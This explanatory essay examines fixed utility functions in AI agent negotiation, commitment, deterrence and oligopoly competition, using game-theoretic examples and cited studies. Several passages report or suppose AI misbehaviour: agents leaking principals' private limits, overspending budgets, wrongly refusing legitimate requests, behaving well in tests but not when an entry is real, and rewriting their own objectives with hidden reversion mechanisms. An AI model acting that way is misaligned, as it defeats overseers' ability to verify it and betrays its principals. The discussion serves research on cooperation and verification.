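# Whether a fixed utility function helps or harms an AI agent in strategic dealings

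## What is fixed when an agent has a fixed utility function

A utility function, or objective, assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent acts to make that number as high as it can. Economists and game theorists use utility functions to describe shoppers, firms and governments, and AI researchers use them to describe software that pursues a goal. An objective is fixed if neither the agent nor anyone it deals with can change it during their dealings, so the agent ranks outcomes the same way whatever others say, offer or threaten.

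A fixed utility function can help an agent or hurt it. People who understand the agent's goals can believe some of its promises and threats, because they can see that it will have reason to carry them out. But they can also predict how it will respond to each move they might make and choose the one that suits them best.

A buyer's agent with a price limit shows both effects. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopper who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would pay up to $1,000, and who leaves the bargaining to an AI agent. The shopper is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Suppose the product is a camera whose owner won't sell it for less than $400. If the owner knows the agent will never pay more than $500, the owner does best to sell at $500. If the owner knows the agent's limit is $1,000, the owner can ask $999 and get it.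 The limit is fixed and known to the owner in both cases, but the shopper gains $500 in the first and $1 in the second.

The $1,000 limit is what the camera is worth to the shopper, so it is part of the objective. The $500 limit is a rule about how to bargain, and an agent that follows it will turn down deals that would leave the shopper better off.

People already delegate purchases this way. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long trial, Project Deal, in which about seventy people let agents built on its Claude models bargain for them. Erdogan and colleagues report that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and that the participants then exchanged the goods.

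### Utility, strategy, equilibrium and commitment

For the camera, the shopper's utility function can be simple: $1,000 minus the price if the agent buys, and zero if it does not. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models negotiate, scores buyers with a formula of this form. The $1,000 is the agent's reservation value, the worst deal it would accept.

Most choices in a negotiation are gambles, and an agent needs a way to rank those too. The usual method is to calculate each choice's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the agent's estimate of its probability and adding up the results. If the owner asks $900, the agent can accept, for a utility of 100, or offer $700 and risk the owner walking away. If it puts the chance of acceptance at one half, the counter-offer is worth ½ × 300 + ½ × 0 = 150, and the agent should keep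 bargaining. If it puts the chance at one quarter, the counter-offer is worth 75, and it should take the $900. The utility function is the same in both cases, but the agent acts differently because its probability estimate is different.

Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that, for prediction, it is enough if a system behaves as though it were maximising expected utility. The agent doesn't need to have a formula stored inside it. This distinction matters for agents built on language models, whose "objective" is often a few sentences of instruction that the model may follow only loosely.

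A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in each situ, and it may include deliberate randomness. "Accept any price under $1,000" is a strategy, and so is "accept $500 or less and refuse everything else". Because a strategy covers every situation in advance, we can analyse a long negotiation as if each side picked one strategy at the start. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) traces this simplification to John von Neumann's work of 1928. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proposed it in 1951 as a general solution for games.

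Suppose that the owner can ask only $900 or $500, and that the agent has only the two strategies just described.

| | Agent accepts anything under $1,000 | Agent accepts only $500 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Owner asks $900 | Owner gains $500, shopper gains $100 | No sale, neither gains |
| Owner asks $500 | Owner gains $100, shopper gains $500 | Owner gains $100, shopper gains $500 |

This small game has two equilibria. In one, the owner asks $900 and the agent accepts anything under $1,000. The owner would lose by asking less, and the shopper would lose if the agent became stricter. In the other, the owner asks $500 and the agent refuses anything higher. The owner would lose the sale by asking more, and the shopper would gain nothing if the agent became more lenient. So the two objectives don't determine the price, even though both are fixed and fully known.

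The $500 equilibrium is weak because it depends on a refusal that the agent would have no reason to carry out. Once the owner has asked $900, buying gains the shopper $100 and refusing gains nothing, so an owner who expects the agent to pursue its objective at every step will ask $900. The shopper can prevent this with a credible commitment. To commit is to give up the freedom to act otherwise later, and a commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to keep it. If the shopper visibly binds the agent to the $500 rule before the owner names a price, the owner has to choose between gaining $100 and gaining nothing. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treated this power to bind oneself as a main source of bargaining strength.

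### Four properties that come apart

Calling an agent "fixed" or "predictable" can mean that it has a fixed objective, a visible objective, a binding strategy or a predictable action. The camera agent can have any of the first three without having the next one in the list.

An agent's objective can be fixed and still hidden. If the $1,000 figure is in the agent's private instructions, the owner has to guess it from the agent's offers. Hiding the figure takes some care. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes training an AI seller that faces three buyers with low, middling and high budgets. Every buyer opens at 25% to 30% of the list price whatever its budget, so the seller learns little from the opening offer and has to probe through conversation. An agent can also reveal the figure outright. In a used-car example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026),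 a buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the seller's agent answers that the seller would go as low as $12,000, which its instructions had told it to keep private.

Making the objective visible does not bind the agent to a strategy. An owner who has seen the $1,000 figure still does not know whether the agent will hold out for $500. Erdogan and colleagues had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play buyer and seller with both sides' values disclosed and a single offer allowed. Sellers that made the offer took 97.3% of the gains in the deals they closed, while sellers that could only respond took 0.4%. The objectives were equally visible in both arrangements, so the difference came from which side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When the agents could exchange six messages, the sellers' shares were closer, at 74.5% and 32.6%.

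A written instruction doesn't necessarily bind an agent either. Li and Shi distinguish revealing a limit from giving way on it, which the car seller's agent does if it hears "take $11,500 or I walk" and agrees. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that some buyer agents paid more than their users' budgets, though the study used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and o3. Newer models are much more reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested thirteen models in 1,800 negotiations each, counting broken price limits and invalid moves among the serious violations. Seven models committed none, and the worst committed them in about 2% of its negotiations. But the limits in that test were reservation values, so an agent pursuing its objective would have obeyed them anyway. A $500 rule for a $1,000 camera is harder to keep, because it requires the agent to refuse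 a profitable deal.

A binding strategy need not make any single action predictable. Everyone at the table knows that a poker program is trying to win chips, and its betting rule may be fixed, but the rule includes bluffing at random with a certain frequency, so opponents cannot read its cards from its bets. In the simplest version, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* shows that a player who chooses each side at random with equal probability has an expected payoff of zero whatever the opponent does, so an opponent gains nothing by knowing the player's aim and rule.

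The camera agent could also choose at random. Suppose the shopper binds it to refuse a $900 demand nine times in ten. The owner can ask only the two prices in the table. Asking $900 gives the owner a one-in-ten chance of gaining $500, or $50 on average, while asking $500 gives a certain $100. The owner therefore asks $500, even without knowing whether the agent would refuse $900 on any one occasion.

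An agent can also act predictably without having an objective. Zhang and colleagues included three mechanical bargainers that concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. Anyone who knew the formula and the limit could compute the next offer. These bargainers secured 27% to 39% of the available gains, while the best AI model secured 69%. The simulated opponents did not study the formula and exploit it, so the bargainers probably did poorly more because they failed to adapt than because they were predictable.

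### Hidden, revisable and mistaken objectives

*Game Theory* lists two usual assumptions of standard game theory: the structure of the game, including the payoffs, is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), and so is the fact that every player maximises expected utility. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) observes that economists normally also treat the utility function as unchangeable and given from outside. Most results about bargaining, deterrence and competition therefore already assume that objectives are fixed and visible. The remaining question is how strategic dealings change when an agent's objective is hidden, revisable or different from what its principal wants.

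An opponent needs skill as well as information to exploit a visible objective. In theory, a party that knows both reservation values can take most of the gains from one that knows only its own, so hiding an objective should help against a capable opponent. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with five AI models haggling over groceries. The side that didn't know the other's reservation value took between 58% and 70% of the gains, with every model and in both roles, because the informed agents drifted towards the ambitious prices their uninformed opponents proposed. This is only weak evidence that disclosure is safe, since the models had no special training for bargaining, and further training on profit made agents better at it.

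When an agent changes its objective, it also changes its measure of success, which raises the question of which objective should be used to judge the change. Miller and colleagues use the old one. In their account, a rational agent adopts a new objective only if it expects the change to lead to better results as measured by the old objective.

The objective may also have been wrong from the start. An agent's true interests are the payoffs by which its success is judged, usually those of its principal, and a written objective may differ from them. Suppose the shopper, hoping for a bargain, tells the agent that the camera is worth only $500. If the owner will not go below $600, the agent walks away, which avoids a $100 loss by its own objective but gives up a $400 gain by the shopper's true interests. Such gaps are sometimes deliberate. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten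 to go to court more convincingly than the motorist it covers, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

### Four forms of exploitation

Exploiting an agent means gaining at its expense by using knowledge of how it will choose. The term covers at least four practices.

- A trader can lead an agent with inconsistent preferences through a series of swaps that guarantees it a loss, which is what Bales means by "exploitable". An agent that will pay $1 to swap camera A for B, another to swap B for C, and another to swap C for A ends up with the camera it started with and $3 less.
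- A counterpart can hold an agent to its reservation value, leaving it barely better off than with no deal. The owner who asks $999 does this.
- An extortionist can threaten harm in order to extract payment. Someone might demand $300 from the agent for not deleting the shopper's photographs.
- A counterpart can satisfy the letter of a written objective while defeating its purpose. If the agent must keep the price under $500, the owner can charge $499 for the camera and $300 for compulsory delivery.

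A remedy for one of these problems may not fix another. A consistent utility function stops the circular swaps, but a consistent shopper still pays $999 to an owner who knows the shopper's limit and can refuse to bargain. Hiding the limit helps against the $999 demand but not against the delivery charge. A visible commitment to pay no more than $500 also protects the shopper from the $999 demand, but it exposes the shopper to the delivery charge and prevents a sale if the owner needs $600.

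To refuse all extortion, an agent must first recognise it, which can be hard. Miller and colleagues imagine two parties dividing $100, one of whom will accept no less than $80. They write that this looks close to blackmail, but that it is hard to say exactly how it differs from a fair demand for $50, or from a café that will not hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An agent that refuses too much also fails its principal. In Li and Shi's tests of thirteen models, one group leaked private information in only 3% of conversations but wrongly refused legitimate requests in 67%. The more discriminating group leaked private information in 12% and wrongly refused legitimate requests in 14%.

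A claim that a fixed utility function helps or harms an agent is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative. The camera agent's fixed objective could be compared with a hidden one, one the agent may revise under pressure, or a different fixed objective such as the mistaken $500 valuation, and the answer may differ each time. The answer can also depend on whether we count the agent's own score, its principal's true interests, or the gains of everyone involved. In one set of trades that Erdogan and colleagues ran between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, when the agents were shown each other's exact valuations instead of only a ranking, the agent with more room to press its advantage gained 11.1 percentage points of the available surplus and its partner lost 22.5.

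## How an objective makes promises and threats believable

The $500 rule helps the camera shopper only if the owner believes the agent would turn down a profitable deal to keep to it. The same difficulty arises with any promise or threat that an agent would be worse off carrying out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation between AI systems, calls the inability to make credible promises or threats a "commitment problem". It cites political scientists who argue that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they lack information or cannot commit. One solution is to change the agent's objective so that it prefers to keep its word.

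### Gaining by giving up freedom

Schelling wrote in a 1956 essay that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls getting the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, an early classic of game theory. Five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then supplied examples.

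As in the camera game, when both sides would accept a range of prices, their preferences alone do not settle the price. A side gives way when it expects the other not to. If one side cannot give way and the other can see this, the other must give way to get a deal.

Schelling illustrates this with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller may not believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. If the house is valuable because it is near the buyer's business, the buyer could make the claim true by moving the business, but then the house would be worth only $16,000 to the buyer, who would gain nothing by buying it at that price. A better method is an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Even at a price just above $16,000, the buyer would gain almost $4,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet,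 ending up about $1,000 worse off than by walking away. A seller who has seen the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Any forfeit above $4,000 would have this effect, and the buyer never has to pay it if the seller accepts $16,000.

The seller can get around the bet by paying the third party a small sum to cancel it, since the third party collects nothing if the buyer holds firm. A commitment must therefore be hard to undo as well as easy to see. Schelling's remedy is for the buyer to make the third party hard to reach, or to bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much.

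A principal can also bind itself by acting through a delegate. The essay describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, so the agent cannot offer more. Another way is to choose a delegate whose motives differ from the principal's. Schelling's 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the examples of extortionists who employ thugs and sadists and governments that give authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows. These delegates make a threat believable because they would be willing to carry it out when the principal would not.

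An AI agent can be either kind of delegate. Its principal can give it a rule it must not break, such as the $500 limit, or an objective under which it prefers to refuse. One advantage of the objective is that an agent that prefers to refuse has no reason to look for a way around its instructions.

Threats depend on commitment more than warnings do. Someone who would want to fight back if attacked can give a warning by saying so. Schelling's difficult case is a threat that nobody would otherwise have reason to carry out, before or after the event, such as a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener has to create a reason to follow through. If the other side sees that reason and gives way, the threatener never has to carry out the threat.

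### An entry game

A small game shows how large the change in the objective has to be. An AI agent runs a business that has a monopoly, and a rival is deciding whether to enter the market. If the rival enters, the agent can share the market or start a price war.

| | Agent's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Rival enters, agent accommodates | 5 | 5 |
| Rival enters, agent fights | 2 | −2 |

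These are the agent's true interests. An agent that pursues them will accommodate, since 5 is more than 2, and a rival that knows this will enter. The agent can threaten a price war, but the rival can see that carrying out the threat would go against the agent's own objective. Fixing that objective makes matters worse for the agent, because it removes any chance that the agent will be tougher than it looks.

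Now suppose the agent's owner adds a penalty of 4 for failing to fight to the agent's objective. Accommodating is then worth 5 − 4 = 1 to the agent and fighting is worth 2, so the agent will fight if the rival enters. The rival would lose 2 by entering, so it stays out and the business earns 10. Any penalty above 3 produces this result. The agent never incurs the penalty, because it fights whenever the rival enters.

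A rival might enter anyway. It may have misread the agent's objective, or committed itself to entering before it learned about the penalty. The business then gets a price war worth 2 instead of a shared market worth 5. If *p* is the probability that the penalty keeps the rival out, the change pays when

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 5,

which means that *p* must exceed 3/8, or 37.5%.

The rival may be unsure whether the penalty exists. If it puts the probability of a fight at *b*, it expects 5(1 − *b*) − 2*b* from entering, so it stays out only if *b* is above 5/7, or about 71%. This threshold is lower when a fight would do more damage. If a price war cost the rival 20 instead of 2, it would stay out at any probability above 20%.

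The rival can be wrong about whether the penalty exists. The next table shows what the business earns, measured by its true interests, depending on whether the penalty exists and whether the rival believes it does.

| | Rival believes in the penalty | Rival does not believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty exists | 10 | 2 |
| Penalty does not exist | 10 | 5 |

A secret penalty gives the worst result, because the rival enters and the agent fights. Bluffing about a penalty earns the agent as much as having a real one if the rival is deterred, and loses less if the rival enters anyway. The rival therefore has good reason to doubt any penalty it cannot check, so an agent with a real penalty needs evidence that a bluffer could not produce.

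After the rival enters, the agent would not remove the penalty, because fighting is still better than giving in under its new objective, but its owner would, because accommodating at that point is worth 3 more to the business. A rival that expects the owner to step in will enter, just as the house seller would buy off the third party. Fixing the objective prevents the owner from removing the penalty. An agent without a penalty gains nothing from a fixed objective, because the rival is deterred by the penalty and by being able to see it.

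Promises work the same way. Suppose Alice can do the agent a favour that costs her 1 and is worth 5 to the agent, and the agent promises to pay her 2 in return. Once it has the favour, the agent would do better to keep the 2, so Alice refuses to help. If Alice can see that the agent's objective includes a penalty above 2 for breaking promises, she helps, and the agent gains 3 and she gains 1. This penalty benefits both of them, whereas the penalty in the entry game makes the business 5 better off and the rival 5 worse off.

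### Tastes that other people can detect

Schelling mentions that a threatener could pretend to have a strong desire for revenge, but this is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful. The economist Robert Frank built a theory on this kind of observation in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but someone known to blush has an advantage in any dealing that requires trust. Frank uses his model to work out which tastes would be useful when people need to bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive, rather than taking tastes as given.

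The magazine Prospect retells two of Frank's examples. In one, two friends consider opening a restaurant, with one cooking and the other keeping the accounts. Each could easily cheat the other, so two purely self-interested people would not start the business. In the other, a farmer wants to stop a neighbour's cattle from straying into the wheat, but a lawsuit would cost more than the damage. A neighbour who thinks the farmer is calculating can ignore the threat to sue, but one who knows the farmer is hot-tempered will probably mend the fence.

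In both examples the taste helps its holder only if other people can detect it reliably enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the restaurant's cook is choosing a bookkeeper. An honest bookkeeper would earn 5 from the business, a dishonest one would earn 8, and a rejected candidate earns nothing. If the cook could judge character perfectly, honest candidates would earn 5 and dishonest ones nothing. If the cook accepts 60% of honest candidates and 40% of dishonest ones, honest candidates earn 3 on average and dishonest ones 3.2, so a conscience is a disadvantage even though the cook judges better than chance. If the cook accepts 80% of honest candidates and 20% of dishonest ones, the averages are 4 and 1.6, and a conscience is a clear advantage.

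Experiments suggest that people may not judge one another accurately enough for the theory to hold. In earlier studies, people made promises face to face and then played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The players predicted their partners' choices better than chance, and some researchers took this as support for the idea that cooperative people can recognise one another. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, disagreed, finding that selfish players still earned more than players who cooperated when they expected cooperation in return. Frank (2005), in a reply also titled *Altruists with Green Beards*, argues that a theorist may add a taste to the self-interested model only if it plausibly does not stop people from acquiring resources in competition. By that standard, the finding is a serious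 problem for Frank's account. It shows that partial visibility may not be enough, although it does not refute the logic of the entry game, where the rival sees the penalty for certain.

### When an agent would rewrite its own objective

The question in Frank's title is mostly hypothetical for people, who can't choose their tastes. A program that can edit its own code might be able to. Suppose the agent in the entry game still has its true payoffs and can make one edit before the rival decides. It expects 5 if it leaves its objective alone and 10 if it adds a visible penalty. It should also make the edit permanent, because a rival that expects the penalty to disappear will enter. So, judged by its current objective, the agent does better if it replaces that objective and gives up the power to restore it.

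This conflicts with a well-known argument that AI systems will protect their objectives. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them, it will spend its future working against what it now values. An agent that can foresee this will protect its objective.

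Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd objective that refers to itself, such as maximising the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its objective that it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might add a taste for costly retribution to its objective and show it to its opponent as a deterrent. Omohundro credits this last idea to Carl Shulman and adds that the opponent must find the display believable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes a cooperative version. An agent that is missing good deals because nobody trusts it could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, one it values for its own sake, and let others verify the change.

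Miller and colleagues develop this exception into a general account. They think three conditions will hold in most cases where an agent wants to change its utility function:

- The agent expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
- The agent cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

Miller and colleagues think the expected gain is probably both necessary and sufficient for an agent to change its objective, but that an agent will rarely expect a gain unless the conditions about other agents also hold. They argue that changing the objective is itself part of the behaviour that better serves the old one, so the agent could not do as well by keeping the old objective and simply acting differently. In the entry game, the rival responds to the agent's objective before the agent can fight.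 An agent that kept its old objective and merely planned to fight would look exactly like one that was going to accommodate.

Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Omohundro's later paper, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), calls the situations in which systems have reason to change their utility functions "rare and artificial". Miller and colleagues think there are a vast number of them. They agree that an AI system far more powerful than everyone else would have no need to change its utility function, so the disagreement is partly about what kind of world AI agents will operate in. The agents that already negotiate purchases depend on how others treat them, but they mostly lack an objective that the other side can inspect.

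### How the power to change weakens trust

The ability to rewrite its objective can also make an agent less trustworthy. Much of the trust between strangers depends on reputation. Suppose an agent would gain 3 by breaking a promise but then lose 1 in each of its next ten deals because nobody would believe it. It would lose more than it gained, so it will keep the promise. Now suppose it could regain trust after a single lost deal by visibly rewriting its objective, and would lose another 1 by doing so. Its total loss would then be only 2, so it will break the promise. Miller and colleagues conclude that others will put less weight on the reputation of an agent that can change itself.

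Such an agent may also come under pressure to make the change. They compare the agent to a person who, before a first date or a criminal trial, could cast a spell that everyone knew would force the caster to tell the truth. Anyone who declined to cast it would look dishonest. Likewise, an agent that could bind itself to honesty but doesn't will lose trust it would have kept if it had never had the option.

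The change may also not be permanent. As in the entry game, an agent does at least as well by seeming to change its objective as by changing it. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that does change its objective, but first hides a computer virus near its own code that will later restore the old objective. Once the agent has the new objective, it does not want to go back, so the virus has to change it against its will. The agent may not know whether an earlier version of itself left such a virus behind. Miller and colleagues expect agents that have changed to spend resources searching for hidden reversion mechanisms and guarding against them, which makes changing less worthwhile.

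A rival's suspicion that the agent will change back can hurt the business even if the suspicion is wrong. In the entry game, the rival enters if it sees more than a 2/7 chance (about 29%) that the agent will have reverted by the time it has to fight. If the change was in fact genuine, the business ends up with 2, less than it would have earned by doing nothing. An agent may therefore want to destroy its means of changing back, and to do so where others can watch.

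### The cost of being unable to lie

A binding preference for honesty helps an agent with every promise it makes, but Miller and colleagues give a case in which it hurts the agent. An agent must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The agent will learn which it is, but the attacker will not. The attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids the surrounding fields if it is unsure. Suppose the agent loses 100 if the attacker destroys the castle, 20 if it raids the fields, and nothing if it stays away.

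Suppose everyone knows the agent can lie. It would call the castle strong whether it was strong or weak, so the attacker ignores what it says and raids the fields, and the agent loses 20 every time.

Now suppose everyone knows that the agent cannot lie but may stay silent. When the castle is strong, the agent says so and loses nothing. When the castle is weak, silence does not help, because the attacker knows that the agent would have said so if the castle were strong. The attacker destroys the castle, and the agent loses 100. Its average loss is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. Economists use the term "unravelling" for this process, in which people take silence as a sign of bad news because anyone with good news could prove it.

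The result depends on the odds that the castle is strong and on how much the agent would lose in a raid. With even odds, honesty is worse whenever the agent would lose less than 50 in a raid. If it would lose 20, and the attacker still raids when unsure, honesty is better when the castle is strong more than 80% of the time. Even an agent that cannot lie could avoid the loss from honesty by visibly binding itself never to discuss the castle. Its silence would then reveal nothing, the attacker would raid, and the agent would lose 20. An agent's designers might therefore do better to bind it to keep its promises but allow it, or even require it, to withhold facts.

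### Commitment as a tool of cooperation and coercion

The same penalty can support a fair exchange with Alice or keep a competitor out of a market. For this reason, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call credible commitment "dual-use" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a review of how groups of AI agents can go wrong. One benefit they note is that an AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it. People cannot forget at will, so a company might show an AI system confidential records that it would never show a human negotiator.

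Believable promises can also help extortionists. Victims of ransomware, software that locks up their data until they pay, are more likely to pay if the attacker can guarantee to restore the data. AI-controlled weapons might also let a state attach believable threats to long and complicated demands. An agent can also harm itself by committing to be generous. Hammond and colleagues mention the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer some people blamed for its bankruptcy.

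Rigid commitments can also be dangerous. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. It made retaliation more believable by leaving little chance to stop it, but a false alarm would be catastrophic for the same reason, since a launch can't be reversed. A similar mistake does less harm in the entry game. An agent that mistakes a harmless rival for an entrant starts a needless price war and earns 2 instead of 10, a loss that a business can survive.

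Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, so people who want to make credible threats have a reason to hand control to AI agents. If several parties do this at once, they may bind themselves to incompatible demands. Hammond and colleagues favour keeping humans involved where the stakes are high, and developing agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. Both measures make mistakes less dangerous, but they also give opponents some reason to doubt that a threat will be carried out.

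They consider reputation more promising, and agents could build one if each had a unique identifier. An agent could become known for carrying out threats as well as for keeping promises, but it would first have to carry out some threats that left it worse off, and escape punishment for them. Reputation may therefore favour cooperation more than a general power to commit does.

### Verifying what an AI system wants

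All of this assumes that others can check an agent's objective. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could show its code to others, or submit it to a trusted program that reports its utility function and nothing else. That would work for a simple program with its objective written on one line, but agents built on language models have no such line. Their aims come from billions of numerical settings adjusted during training and from the instructions they receive, and nobody can yet read a complete utility function from these.

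*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews theoretical work on agents that can read each other's code and reports mixed results. When agents can simulate one another at some cost, they can cooperate if distrust is the only obstacle, but simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. Full transparency can lead to unstable outcomes. In experiments where language-model agents could see each other's programs, some cooperated and some deceived. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual code-reading had no practical applications yet.

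Other methods verify only which system is running. Hammond and colleagues list cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a given output, or that a developer trained a model in the stated way. These proofs could stop an agent's owner from showing the rival one model and using another, but the rival in the entry game needs to know what the model will do.

The rival could combine such a proof with tests, since the same software can run many times. Suppose the agent's owner proves which model and instructions it uses and lets the rival run a copy. The rival stages an entry 20 times, and the copy fights every time. With 95% confidence, the chance of a fight in such a test is at least 86%, well above the 71% needed to keep the rival out. But the result applies to a real entry only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in reality. An agent that wants to deter the rival without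 bearing the losses of a fight has a strong reason to fight in the tests and accommodate when the entry is real, if it can tell them apart.

For now, it is often easier to make the commitment outside the agent, as Schelling's house buyer did. The business owner could place a deposit worth 4 with an independent party, to be forfeited if the agent accommodates. The rival would then need to check only the deposit and its terms. Automated contracts could hold such deposits for AI agents, although *Policy-Conditioned Policies* cautions that decentralised cryptographic commitment systems bring security risks. A deposit also covers only conduct that the contract can detect. A price war leaves a public record, but it would be much harder to write a contract that detects whether an agent has bargained in good faith.

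## Competition between firms whose objectives are visible

The penalty in the entry game deters a rival, so the agent never has to act on it. When two firms already share a market, neither can keep the other out, but an owner may still earn more by giving its agent an objective other than profit. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers proposed it in 1985, with managers who care about output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) derives the incentives that competing owners would choose for their managers. An owner who uses an AI agent can try to write the objective directly instead of designing a manager's pay.

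### Rewarding an agent for selling more

Firms A and B sell the same product, and each has an agent that decides how much to produce. Buyers pay less per unit as total output rises, so suppose the profit on each unit is 12 minus total output. If A produces *a* units and B produces *b*, A's profit is *a*(12 − *a* − *b*).

An agent that maximises profit subtracts the other firm's output from 12 and produces half of the result. When both agents do this, each produces 4 units, earns 4 on each unit and makes a profit of 16.

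Now A's owner tells its agent to count every unit sold as worth 3 more than it is. The agent maximises *a*(15 − *a* − *b*), so it produces half of 15 − *b*. B's agent sees this objective and expects A to produce more, which makes B's units worth less, so it cuts back. Each agent maximises its objective given the other's output when A produces 6 and B produces 3. The firms earn 3 on each unit, so A's true profit is 18 and B's is 9.

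Once B has settled on producing 3, A would earn the most by producing 4.5, for a profit of 20.25, but the bonus leads A's agent to produce more than that. A's owner would therefore like to remove the bonus at that point, so the objective has to be fixed as well as visible, as in the entry game.

If B's agent cannot see the bonus, it goes on producing 4. A's agent then produces 5.5, and the firms earn 2.5 on each unit. A's profit is 13.75, less than the 16 it would have made without the bonus. The bonus raises A's expected profit only if the chance that B's agent sees it is above about 53%.

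A could also earn 18 by visibly binding itself to produce 6 units whatever happens. The two methods give different results when conditions change. Suppose demand falls, so that price minus cost is 6 minus total output. The agent with the bonus would cut its output to 4 and earn 4, the same as it would without the bonus. An agent bound to produce 6 would earn nothing.

B's owner can use a bonus too. The best bonus for A is (12 − B's bonus)/4, and the same rule holds for B. If B's owner offers no bonus, A's best bonus is 3. If each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both set a bonus of 2.4.

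| | B has no bonus | B has a bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A has no bonus | A earns 16, B earns 16 | A earns 10.24, B earns 17.92 |
| A has a bonus of 2.4 | A earns 17.92, B earns 10.24 | A earns 11.52, B earns 11.52 |

Each owner does better with the bonus whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither had one. Buyers gain from the bonuses because total output rises from 8 to 9.6 and the price falls by 1.6. Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort their managers' incentives less when they are unsure about costs in advance, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

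### Why price competition reverses the sign

The bonus would be a mistake if the agents chose prices instead of quantities. Suppose the two products are similar but not identical. Each firm sells 4 units when both charge the same markup over cost. A firm that charges 1 more than its rival sells one unit fewer, and the rival sells one unit more. If both agents maximise profit, each charges a markup of 4 and earns 16, as before.

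If A's owner visibly gives its agent a bonus of 3 for each unit sold, the agent cuts its markup to 2. B's agent responds by cutting its own to 3, and A's profit falls to 10. A's owner does better to visibly deduct 3 per unit from the agent's reward, so that the agent acts as if its costs were higher than they are. A's agent then raises its markup to 6, B's agent raises its own to 5, and A earns 18 while selling only 3 units.

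| | Quantity game, with a bonus per unit | Price game, with a charge per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents maximise profit | 16 each | 16 each |
| A's agent has a visible bonus or charge of 3 | A earns 18, B earns 9 | A earns 18, B earns 25 |
| The same, but B cannot see it | A earns 13.75, B earns 10 | A earns 13.75, B earns 22 |
| Both owners choose the best bonus or charge | 11.52 each (bonus of 2.4) | 32 each (charge of 4) |

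In both games, A's owner gains only through B's reaction. A wants B to produce less or charge more. B produces less when it expects A to produce more, so in a quantity game A's agent should be more aggressive than its owner's interests require. In a price game the agent should be less aggressive, because B charges more when it expects A to charge more.

When both owners do this, the price game ends with markups of 8 instead of 4. The example exaggerates the size of the increase because its buyers purchase 8 units in total at any price, but the direction is general for this kind of competition. Sklivas (1987) found that delegation moves firms that compete on quantity towards perfect competition and firms that compete on price towards collusion. The owners don't need to agree on anything, as long as each lets the other see what its agent is trying to do.

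### How general the advantage is

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2007, proved that some distortion pays in almost every game of a broad class. They assume that:

- each player chooses from a continuous range, such as an output or a price;
- payoffs change smoothly with these choices;
- the equilibrium does not lie at the edge of the range;
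- the players see one another's objectives and play a Nash equilibrium given those objectives.

The theorem concerns a distortion of variable strength, such as the bonus, which becomes a charge when negative. For almost every combination of game and distortion, a player facing an undistorted opponent earns more at some nonzero strength than at zero. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that a combination picked at random would be certain to satisfy the claim.

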